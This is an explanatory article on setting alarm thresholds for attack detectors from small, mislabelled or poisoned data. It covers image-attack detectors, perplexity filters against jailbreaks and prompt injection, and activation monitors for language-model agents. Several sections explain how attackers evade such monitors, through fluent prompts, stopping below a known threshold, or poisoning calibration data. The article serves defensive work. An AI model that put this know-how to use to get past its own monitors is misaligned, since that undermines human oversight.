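# Setting defence thresholds from noisy, small or poisoned data

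## How a defence threshold is set from data

A detector is a program that screens the inputs to a larger system for attacks. Examples include spam filters, network intrusion alarms, and the monitors that companies run alongside chatbots and language-model agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools). Most detectors give each input a score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and flag or block every input that scores above a fixed cut-off, the threshold. Designers rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they estimate it from a dataset. If the dataset is small, has wrong labels or includes records from an attacker, the threshold can end up too low, which blocks ordinary users, or too high, which lets attacks through.

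### From an input to a decision

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector of this kind for adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on a "squeezed" copy with fewer colours or smoother pixels. Each run yields a list of probabilities, one per class. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, and ranges from 0 to 2. The two predictions are nearly the same for an ordinary photograph, but squeezing often removes the effect of an attacker's finely tuned changes, and the predictions then differ sharply.

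Xu and colleagues used only legitimate images to choose a threshold that no more than 5% of them exceeded. With their best combination of squeezers, the threshold was 0.0029 for handwritten digits and 1.2128 for ImageNet photographs. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above the threshold for digits but below the one for photographs. A raw score means little unless it is compared with the scores of ordinary inputs, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out about outlier detectors in general in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

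Current monitors for language models use the same two steps. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the probe outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. The score rises as a harmful request continues, and the monitor raises a flag at the first token whose score is above the threshold.

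### Three jobs for data

A detector's scoring model learns from the fitting set, and the scores of the calibration set determine its threshold. Alfano and colleagues fitted their probe on 52,387 conversations, set the threshold on a separate 6,390, and tested the result on a further 6,282.

Some detectors also keep a reference set of stored examples, which they compare with each new input. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies one such detector, MTK, which looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. MTK stores 1,600 prompts, half benign and half malicious. It sorts them by how close their representations inside the language model are to that of the new prompt, then computes the score from the order in which benign and malicious prompts appear.

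Tehabsim and colleagues define the threshold τ as a high quantile of the scores s(x; R) over all x in C, where s(x; R) is the score of input x given reference set R, and C is a set of benign calibration inputs. The detector flags x when s(x; R) > τ. Changing C moves only the threshold, while changing R alters both the scores and the threshold. Recalibration recomputes the threshold from new or cleaned data while the scoring model stays fixed, so it can correct a misplaced threshold but cannot help a detector that scores attacks below benign inputs.

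In practice, small projects often fit and calibrate on the same data, while more careful ones add a further dataset. For example, *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector for adversarial images, uses separate development data and finishes choosing the model before the final calibration.

### The quantile rule

The operator starts with a false-positive budget α, the highest share of benign inputs that the defence may flag. The share it actually flags is the false-positive rate. The standard rule sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the benign calibration scores. With 1,000 benign scores and a budget of 5%, the operator sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 950th, which leaves 50 scores, or 5%, above the threshold. If the 950th score is 0.62, the defence flags an input with a score of 0.63 and passes one with a score of exactly 0.62.

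Statisticians prefer a slightly higher rank. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration scores. In the example, that is the 951st score. A new benign input from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 positions among the 1,000 old scores. Its chance of scoring above the 950th is therefore 51 in 1,001, or 5.09%, and its chance of scoring above the 951st is 50 in 1,001, just under 5%. The correction is trivial at this sample size but grows as the sample shrinks. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors, points out that a threshold at the maximum of N benign scores has a false-alarm rate of 1/(N + 1), so the rate is set by the sample size rather than chosen.

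The corrected rule belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the output of any model. It guarantees that a fresh benign input has at most an α chance of being flagged. That chance is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but as Bates and colleagues stress, a real operator has only one. With 1,000 scores and the 951st as threshold, the true false-positive rate falls between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of draws, and it exceeds 5% in nearly half of all draws. *VoteAlign* uses a stricter rule, which raises the rank until the chance of exceeding the false-positive budget drops below a chosen tolerance. If that tolerance is also 5%, the threshold moves up to the 962nd score. Attacks that score between the old and new thresholds then pass.

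Detectors that give whole-number scores produce many ties, so lowering the threshold by one point can flag a large block of additional benign inputs. Alfano and colleagues met this problem with language models that rated harm from 0 to 100. The operator must also decide what counts as one input. Alfano and colleagues counted whole sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt otherwise harmless work. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign validation sessions, their probe flagged 5.44% of benign test sessions, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, a rate measured per chunk (one request, action or explanation within a session) rather than per session.

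The quantile rule needs no examples of attacks, so it is easy to apply, but for the same reason meeting its false-alarm budget doesn't guarantee any protection. A detector that returned random numbers would meet a 5% budget and catch only 5% of attacks. Other rules do use examples of attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. A threshold set this way depends on which attacks are in the validation set.

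### Ranking well and catching little

A defence's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags. Like the false-positive rate, it depends on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign input. An AUROC of 1 means every attack scores above every benign input, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

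A high AUROC can hide a useless defence. Take 100 benign inputs and 10 attacks, and suppose that all ten attacks score above 90 of the benign inputs and below the other ten. Each attack outranks 90% of the benign inputs, so the AUROC is 0.90, which sounds respectable. The detection rate depends entirely on the budget:

| False-positive budget | Threshold | Benign inputs flagged | Attacks flagged |
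|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99th smallest benign score | 1 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 95th smallest benign score | 5 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| 10% | 90th smallest benign score | 10 of 100 | 10 of 10 |

Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a real detector. Against one family of jailbreaks on the model Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but a detection rate of only 11.4% at a nominal 5% budget. Raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11.4% to 100%, because most of the attacks had scored just below the threshold. Results like this are one reason *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) warns against summarising performance across all thresholds in a single number when only strict thresholds matter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which compared detectors for malicious instructions in prompts,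 likewise found that the models with the best ranking were not always the best at strict budgets.

Strict false-positive budgets matter because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks and the detector catches all of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 benign inputs, so about five in six alarms are false.

### Probabilities are a separate matter

Many detectors output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but flagging everything above 0.5 can produce many false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests probes that screen the tool outputs an agent reads, such as emails and web pages, for instructions planted by an attacker. The probes send suspicious outputs to a slower second check. If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, the standard probe with a threshold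 of 0.5 would send 315,000 of every million outputs to that check. Kale and Vishwanath also set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the normal tool outputs in the training applications. At that threshold, the same probe still stopped a median of 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

Probability calibration adjusts scores until they match observed frequencies, so that about half of the inputs with a calibrated score of 0.5 are attacks. It differs from threshold calibration, which chooses a cut-off to meet a budget. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats the calibration of probability estimates separately from methods that guarantee an error rate. Stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order does not affect the quantile rule's decisions, because the same inputs lie above the same rank. Probabilities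 also depend on how common attacks are. If attacks become ten times rarer while the benign traffic stays the same, a calibrated probability of 0.5 is no longer correct, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold does not change.

### Why the calibration scores should come from unseen data

A scoring model's scores on its fitting set can be misleading because the model has already adapted to that data. For example, a detector might score each input by its distance to the nearest stored benign example. If the operator calibrates the threshold on those same stored examples, each one is its own nearest neighbour, so every distance is zero and so is the threshold. The detector then flags every new input that is not an exact copy of a stored example.

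Real cases are milder, but the error is usually in the same direction. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes how overfitting a model that predicts a quantity typically makes its errors smaller on the fitting data than on new data, so margins based on the fitting errors are too narrow. Similarly, if a detector that learns what benign inputs look like overfits, its scores on the benign fitting data are too low, so the threshold is set too low and there are more false alarms than the budget allows.

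When a threshold is set from the data used to fit the model, the gap between the target false-alarm rate and the rate on new data varies. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) derived thresholds from training scores for a target rate of 1%. On held-out data, the rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% for four simpler datasets, but it drifted above the target for two datasets with many more variables. The paper attributes this drift to a poorer fit of the underlying model. Reusing the fitting data can therefore be harmless, but the operator can only confirm this by checking the rate on data the model has not seen.

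Every example held back for calibration is one fewer for fitting the model. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a compromise for small datasets. The operator splits the data into several parts, fits a model with each part left out in turn, and uses that model to score the omitted part. Every example is then used for both fitting and calibration, though the guarantees are weaker than those from a separate calibration set.

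### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the calibration inputs labelled benign are benign, that there are enough of them, that they are independent, and that future benign inputs will come from the same source. Independence can be relaxed to exchangeability, which requires only that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Fifty near-copies of one email carry little more information than a single example, but the rule counts them as fifty. They violate even this weaker assumption when the next message comes from someone else.

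The same-source condition matters because the false-alarm rate depends on the traffic as well as the detector. Alfano and colleagues applied the same probe and threshold that had flagged 5.44% of benign sessions in their main test to 3,217 benign coding sessions from another collection, and only 0.56% were flagged. The change of source lowered the false-alarm rate in this case, but it can just as well push the rate above the budget.

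Each assumption can fail. When there are too few examples, a handful of high scores determines the threshold. Label noise comes from honest mistakes that mark attacks as benign or benign inputs as attacks. Contamination means that data the operator believes is benign contains unnoticed attacks or other foreign samples, and any high scores among them can raise the threshold. In poisoning, an attacker who can write or alter some of the records does so deliberately to shift the threshold or distort the scoring model. Unrepresentative data comes from a source unlike the traffic the defence will face, even if it is free of tampering and correctly labelled.

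## Thresholds at the edge of the training data: image logits and prompt perplexity

The quantile rule places the threshold inside the range of benign scores, which causes some false alarms. Some designers have instead placed it at the outer edge of a dataset, where few or none of the collected examples cross it. An early detector for adversarial images and one of the first filters for jailbreak prompts both used this approach. A threshold at the edge can depend on one or two extreme examples, which flawed data often contains.

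### Logits and over-optimised images

An image classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If two classes have logits of 30 and 10, the probability of the first is about two parts in a billion below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. If the first logit rises to 100, the computed probability is still 1.

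A typical attack program changes the pixels in many small steps, each of which raises the logit of a chosen wrong class. The classifier may be fully confident in the wrong answer after a few steps, but the program can keep raising the logit. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) calls the resulting images over-optimised adversarial examples. In one demonstration, Ozbulak and colleagues altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways. The classifier labelled all three versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, but their logits were very different. They therefore used the highest logit as the suspicion score.

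### A separate threshold for each class

Ordinary logits vary between classes and between classifiers, so each class needs its own threshold. Ozbulak and colleagues took the training images of a class that the model had classified correctly and found the quartiles of their logits. A quarter of the values lie below the first quartile, Q1, and three quarters lie below the third, Q3. The distance between them is the interquartile range, or IQR. The threshold is

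T = Q3 + k × IQR,

and the detector flags any image whose logit is higher. The formula comes from the boxplot, a chart that the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1977. Tukey used k = 1.5 to mark mild outliers and k = 3 for extreme ones.

Ozbulak and colleagues tried several values of k on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet).

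| Dataset and model | Genuine images flagged at k = 3 | Smallest k that flags none | Share of adversarial logit range above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

The false-positive rates are very low, but k alone does not determine them, because they also depend on the shape of the upper tail, which the quartiles do not describe. If the logits followed a bell curve, k = 3 would flag about one genuine image in a million, whereas the highest observed rate is 0.07%, or 700 in a million. The operator therefore has to measure the rate after choosing k.

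The last column measures how much of the logit range lies above the threshold. It does not count attacks, although Ozbulak and colleagues describe it as an approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. They generated up to 5,000 adversarial images per dataset and recorded the highest logit they could reach for each class. They then subtracted the threshold from that maximum, divided by the maximum, and averaged over classes, using the smallest k that flagged no genuine image. If the highest adversarial logit is 1,000 and the threshold is 50, the formula gives 95%, even if every real attack stops at 30 and goes undetected. The figures are higher for ImageNet largely because attacks can push logits much further on large images, to about 200 times the MNIST maximum.

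An attacker who knows about the threshold can easily stop early by adding a limit on the logit to the attack program, as Ozbulak and colleagues admit. They recommend their method as a first check that takes little computation, placed in front of a stronger defence. They also argue that it is unfair to the defender to assume an attacker who knows both the model and the defence.

### One stray value under three rules

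Ozbulak and colleagues chose quartiles because outliers distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a class has ten training images with logits of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 19, and an image with a logit of 100 replaces the one with 19. The new image might be a corrupted file, or an over-optimised adversarial image that someone labelled with its target class. Restricting the data to correctly classified images would not remove the adversarial image, because the model's prediction matches its label.

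| Rule | Threshold from clean data | Threshold with the stray value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 19 | 100 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 23.6 | 104.6 |
| Q3 + 3 × IQR | 32 | 32 |

For the quartile rule, the middle of the lower five values is 12 and the middle of the upper five is 17, so the IQR is 5 and the threshold is 17 + 15 = 32. With the stray value, the upper five are 15, 16, 17, 18 and 100. Their middle value is still 17, so the threshold stays at 32. Some software interpolates the quartiles and gives a slightly different threshold, but the stray value does not change that one either.

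The mean rule does worst. The stray value raises the mean from 14.5 to 22.6 and the standard deviation from 3.0 to 27.3, which puts the threshold above the stray value itself. Statisticians call this masking. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates it with five length measurements, one of which is recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The wrong value lies only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so a cut-off of 2.5 misses it. No value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. That limit is 1.79 for five values and 2.85 for ten, so with ten training images the mean rule can never flag any of them, however extreme.

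The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the data someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For the maximum and the mean, one value is enough. Rousseeuw and Hubert give a breakdown point of 25% for the IQR. In the example, replacing the 18 with a second stray value still leaves the threshold at 32. Replacing the 17 with a third raises Q3 to 100 and the threshold to 364, so the quartile rule does more damage than the maximum rule once it fails.

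Contamination below the breakdown point can still move the threshold, though only by a limited amount. If the stray 100 had replaced the 10 instead of the 19, both quartiles would have moved up one place, giving a threshold of 33. If the clean data follow a bell curve, replacing 10% of them with very high values moves Q3 + 3 × IQR from about 4.7 to about 5.6 standard deviations above the clean mean.

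The breakdown point of the ordinary quantile rule is about equal to its false-positive budget, so a stricter budget leaves less room for contamination. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 5% budget, fifty very high stray values can sit above the threshold, but if there are fifty-one, one of them becomes the threshold. With a 1% budget, eleven are enough to do this.

### Choosing k so that no genuine image is flagged

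The quartile rule resists stray values only if k is fixed in advance. Ozbulak and colleagues thought k = 3 was mostly sufficient, but they also thought it reasonable to want a threshold that rejects no genuine image. For their coverage results they used the smallest k that rejected no genuine image in the training and test sets combined. In the ten-image example with the stray 100, the smallest such k is (100 − 17)/5 = 16.6, and the threshold is 17 + 16.6 × 5 = 100. Choosing k this way gives the same threshold as the maximum rule, so the breakdown point is again one value.

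The damage also spreads to other classes, because Ozbulak and colleagues used one k for all the classes in a dataset. Suppose a second class has clean logits from 20 to 29. When the bad image in the first class raises k from 3 to 16.6, the second class's threshold rises from 42 to 110, far above its highest clean logit.

In the published results, the smallest k never exceeded 4.9, so these datasets evidently held no genuine image as extreme as the one in the example. But the test images helped to choose k, so the absence of false flags among them was guaranteed and cannot be used to estimate how often new images would be falsely flagged. The required k also tends to rise as a dataset grows, since a larger sample is likely to contain more extreme values.

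In a related criticism, the statisticians Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025) object in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet* that Tukey's fixed values of k ignore sample size. They review several alternatives, including one that raises k from 1.5 for ten observations to about 2.2 for a thousand. *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot* (2026) likewise warns that a fixed k often produces too many false flags in larger samples. This matters to an analyst who wants a clean chart of one dataset, but a detector's operator cares about the share of inputs flagged, which does not grow with the dataset when k is fixed. Setting k = 3 would have kept the protection against stray images with only 0.07% false flags.

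A small class creates a different problem, because its quartiles are unstable even when every image is genuine. For bell-shaped scores, the threshold Q3 + 3 × IQR has a standard error of about 5.6/√n standard deviations. That is 0.18 with 1,000 images but about 1.3 with 20, so two equally clean samples of the same class could easily give different thresholds. The class needs more images, which curation can't supply.

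Curation can help with the stray image, because under the zero-flag rule a single image determines k, and a person could find and inspect it in minutes. If it turned out to be corrupt, removing it and recalculating would lower the thresholds for all classes. Ozbulak and colleagues count easy recalculation as a strength, since the operator can update the thresholds whenever new training data arrives. One bad new image would barely matter with k fixed at 3, but if the operator also resets k to avoid all false flags, a single bad image in any update could raise the thresholds for all classes. Even perfectly clean data would not stop an attacker who keeps the logit below the threshold.

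### Feature squeezing and its 5% budget

In their earlier work on feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5% from the start. They calibrated on half of their legitimate images, roughly 450 to 550 per dataset. With 450 images, about 22 scores may lie above the threshold, so one stray image can move the threshold only to the next score up.

Xu and colleagues checked the thresholds on the other half of the images. The false-positive rate was 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet. They describe all three as near 5%, but the ImageNet overshoot, which appeared only on these held-out images, is larger than chance alone would usually produce with samples of this size.

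Their work also suggests that a lower threshold makes it harder for an informed attacker to avoid detection. Another group had designed an attack that changes the classifier's answer while keeping the feature-squeezing score below a known threshold. It succeeded every time against an earlier version of the detector for digits, which had a threshold of 0.3076. Xu and colleagues ran it against their own version, with a threshold of 0.0029, and it succeeded 68% of the time. They credit both the lower threshold and a different classifier. When they also limited how far the attack could change each pixel, to a level that many papers treat as reasonable, its success rate fell to 1%. Stray calibration images that raise the threshold therefore also make the attacker's work easier.

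### The highest perplexity in a set of harmful prompts

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Its logarithm is the average negative log of the probability the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Random strings have higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Perplexity became a defence against attacks such as GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings usually read as gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters against them. One scored the whole prompt, while the other split it into windows of ten tokens and used the highest score. The threshold was the highest perplexity found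 in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without attack strings. A request from the collection therefore always passed unless an added string pushed the score above the threshold.

Both filters caught nearly every GCG prompt, but they also flagged some ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chatbots. Averaged over five language models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With one of the models, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues call dropping that many legitimate queries "untenable" and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

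A threshold set at the maximum of a large sample should flag very few new examples from the same source, so the high false-positive rate suggests that the two sets of prompts differ. The harmful requests were a poor guide to how unusual an ordinary instruction can be. Cleaning them would not have helped and could have made matters worse. If a curator had removed an oddly worded request with the highest perplexity, the threshold would have dropped and the filter would have flagged at least as many ordinary prompts. The operator needs to calibrate the threshold on ordinary prompts instead.

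A deployed product shows the weakness of a mean-based threshold. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a feature of its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a score equal to a prompt's length divided by its perplexity. Long, fluent prompts therefore score highest. The default threshold, 89.79, is the mean score of a collection of jailbreaks. It detects 31.19% of them and flags 7.44% of the other prompts. The median jailbreak scores only 47.32, but a few very high scores, up to 1,380.55, pull the mean to almost twice that. A threshold at the median would by definition catch about half of the jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate would be higher than 7.44% but below 25%, since three quarters of the other prompts score no more than 18.78. (A second check in the same product takes its threshold from the second-lowest of 50 attack scores.)

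Cleaning the data could also have helped a little here. NVIDIA reports finding mislabelled examples among the false positives during manual inspection. Correcting those labels would lower the measured false-positive rate. It would also change the mean, because the corrected examples would join the jailbreaks. Many other false positives resembled the standing instructions developers write for a chatbot. These were apparently benign, so relabelling would not remove them from the false positives.

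### Fluent attacks

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided the main calibration problem in Jain and colleagues' test but still got poor protection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* studies malicious instructions hidden in material that Gemini retrieves, such as an email. The researchers set the perplexity threshold to flag 1% of held-out benign data, a rate they considered high. Their best attack on Gemini 2.0 nevertheless succeeded more than 90% of the time.

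The result depended on how the attack was written. One of Shi and colleagues' three attack programs produces random-looking tokens, and the other two write natural language. In a separate test on the older Gemini 1.5, the perplexity filter caught 68% to 75% of the random-looking attacks while flagging at most 1% of benign emails. Scoring the text in windows of 20 tokens raised detection to about 90% at the same 1% limit. Natural-language attacks have no comparable spike in perplexity. Shi and colleagues also note that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

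Attackers can also aim for fluency directly. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) includes tests on attacks in the style of AutoDAN, a program that builds its string one token at a time, choosing each token to make a harmful answer more likely while keeping the text readable. The older GCG program struggled to do both in Jain and colleagues' tests. When they gave low perplexity a small weight in GCG's search, the attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With any larger weight, the attacks stopped working.

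For some attacks, benign and malicious texts overlap so much that moving the threshold cannot help. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of adversarial documents planted in collections that a chatbot searches for answers. The AUROC was 0.548 for a collection of general questions and 0.760 for questions that require several documents. For financial questions it was 0.197, far below chance, because the adversarial documents were usually more fluent, with a mean perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1 for the clean documents. Reversing the rule to flag low perplexity would catch more of the attacks but also flag the most fluent legitimate passages.

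*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an August 2026 audit, found the same problem with jailbreaks taken mostly from public sources. It tested 100 prompts that use role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios on six language models with five settings of a perplexity filter, which gave 3,000 records. The perplexity check never fired. In 346 records, the prompt passed the perplexity check and the model produced harmful content. A separate check based on token ratios filtered 803 records.

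The 3,000 records contain only 100 distinct prompts, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Zero detections among 100 independent prompts would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Even that rate would offer negligible protection, and the attackers had made no special effort to evade the filter. Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could restore detection without discarding most benign traffic, because the attacks score at or below the benign range. They did not measure how many benign prompts the filter would block, so the claim about benign traffic is less certain. But if the attacks do score that low, removing bad records from the calibration set cannot fix the filter. A better detector would need a score that separates fluent attacks from ordinary text.

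## Too few benign examples: alarm thresholds for language-model agents

Even a detector whose scores separate attacks well needs enough benign examples to set its threshold. These can be scarce for language-model agents. A developer can easily run an agent thousands of times, but if the runs cover only a few dozen tasks, their scores give little information about new tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited monitors that read a model's internal activations. One had too little data to support any threshold at the planned false-alarm budgets. Another had enough data but still raised almost twice as many false alarms as its budget allowed.

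### Four monitors and a cautious rule

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, used four test settings. In MUP, short for Models Under Pressure, the monitor classifies a single prompt as high-stakes or not. In LASR, it predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. The other two involve agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool result that the agent reads. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after the planted text arrives and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates SuiteCRM, a customer-management program, through a browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

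In every setting, Gao compared the activation monitor with one that uses only the visible text and with a combination of the two. All three used the same rule, which takes the r-th highest benign calibration score as the threshold. A larger r means a lower threshold, which catches more attacks but risks more false alarms. For each r, Gao computed a 95% upper confidence bound on the true false-positive rate, then fixed r at the largest value whose bound was within the budget. If even the highest score gives a bound above the budget, the policy abstains by setting an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

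### How far the true rate can stray

The upper bound comes from an argument about ranks. If we replace each benign score with the share of all benign traffic that would score higher, a median input gets 0.5, and an input that only 2% of traffic outscores gets 0.02. Without ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original scores. The r-th highest of m independent scores therefore has the r-th smallest of m independent uniform shares. That share is the false-positive rate of a threshold placed at that score, and it follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution with mean r/(m + 1). Ties can only lower the true rate, as long as the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

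With 100 benign scores and a 5% false-positive budget, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The true false-positive rate at that threshold follows Beta(5, 96), which has a mean of 4.95% but a 5% chance of exceeding 8.9%. Gao's rule allows this threshold only for a 10% budget. For a 5% budget, it uses the second-highest score, where the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 4.7%.

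In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this spread for a detector that flags adversarial images by inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. They used 100 randomly drawn benign images to set the threshold for a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, then checked it on 5,000 other images. Over 100 such draws, the false-positive rate averaged 5.25% with a standard deviation of 2.00 percentage points, compared with the roughly 2.1 points that the Beta distribution predicts. One draw in twenty gave a rate of about 8.3% or more.

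With 1,000 calibration images, the standard deviation fell to 0.59 points, and with 2,500 it fell to 0.25. The last figure is slightly too low because Yun and colleagues drew every calibration set from the same pool of 5,000 images, so the larger sets overlapped heavily.

A strict limit on false alarms requires far more data for the same relative precision. *FARE* (2026), a method for catching bait-and-switch image generators, gives an example with 10,000 calibration images and a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The true rate is between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of draws of the calibration set.

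Bates and colleagues' warning about guarantees that hold only on average therefore matters most when the calibration set is small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) raises the same warning for engineering, where each data point may come from a computationally demanding simulation. Simulations in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) confirmed that the usual threshold stays within a 5% budget only about half the time, even with roughly 500 benign examples.

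### The smallest sample that supports a threshold

The most cautious finite threshold is the highest calibration score. Its true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores lie below the level that a share α of benign traffic exceeds. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)^m. If the operator tolerates a chance δ of exceeding the budget, this probability must be at most δ, which gives

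m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. For a 10% budget, the formula gives log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4, so the operator needs 29 benign examples. A 5% budget gives 58.4, or 59 examples, and a 1% budget gives 298.1, or 299. Three divided by the budget is a good approximation of the number needed. Tong and colleagues used the formula for classifiers in general. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applies it to factory inspection and cites a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks for the underlying method. It gives a minimum of 2,995 examples for a 0.1% budget.

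The minimum depends on how strong a guarantee the operator wants:

| False-positive budget | Guarantee on average only | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |

The conformal rule keeps the false-alarm rate within budget only on average. With 19 benign examples and a 5% budget, it sets the threshold at the highest score, which leaves a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of a monitor for surgery, uses the 90% standard.

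A minimum-size sample also lets one stray attack determine the threshold, because the threshold is set at the highest score. With 69 benign inputs in MUP, Gao's rule still picked the highest score for a 5% budget. In AgentDojo it picked the second highest, which two stray values could raise, and in LASR the twelfth highest. The 95% confidence does not cover stray attacks, because the derivation assumes that all m scores are benign. Checking a few dozen records by hand can remove stray attacks, but the clean subset still has to meet the minimum size.

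### Twenty-three templates

For ST-WebAgentBench, Gao counted each intent template as one independent example. An intent template is a task pattern from which the benchmark produces several safe and unsafe variants. The calibration set had 23 benign templates. The smallest budget that m examples can support is 1 − δ^(1/m), which for 23 examples at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or 12.2%. No threshold could therefore meet a budget of 10% or 5%, and the policy abstained at both.

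The activation monitor ranked the test examples fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874. But its threshold was infinite, so it never raised an alarm and its false-positive rate was zero. Gao leaves this rate out of the results, where it would have made an unusable monitor look excellent.

Abstaining at this point is a strict choice. Setting the threshold at the highest of 23 scores gives an average false-positive rate of 1 in 24, or 4.2%, and a 91% chance that the true rate is at most 10%. If Gao had asked for 90% confidence, 22 templates would have been enough for the 10% budget. Gao's own standard would have been met with six more templates than the 23 available. Tong and colleagues give an operator with too few examples the same two options, a larger budget or a larger chance of exceeding it. Either is defensible if the operator decides before seeing the test results.

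An infinite threshold is also unsafe as a default for a security monitor, because it lets every attack pass. Gao recommends that operators whose monitor abstains use other safeguards, such as giving the agent fewer permissions and escalating cases.

### Why ten attempts are not ten examples

Gao ran each AgentDojo case ten times, with some randomness in the agent's output so that the runs could differ. In the calibration set, 670 runs reached the point where the monitor reads the activations. These runs came from only 103 cases, 100 of which had at least one safe run, so the set contained 100 independent benign examples.

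Runs of one case share the user's task and the planted instruction, so their scores tend to be similar. At the extreme, ten runs of each of 23 templates would give 230 scores, but all ten scores for a template would be the same. An operator who put 230 into the formula would conclude that a budget of 1.3% was achievable. The correct limit would still be 12.2%, because the extra runs add no information about other tasks.

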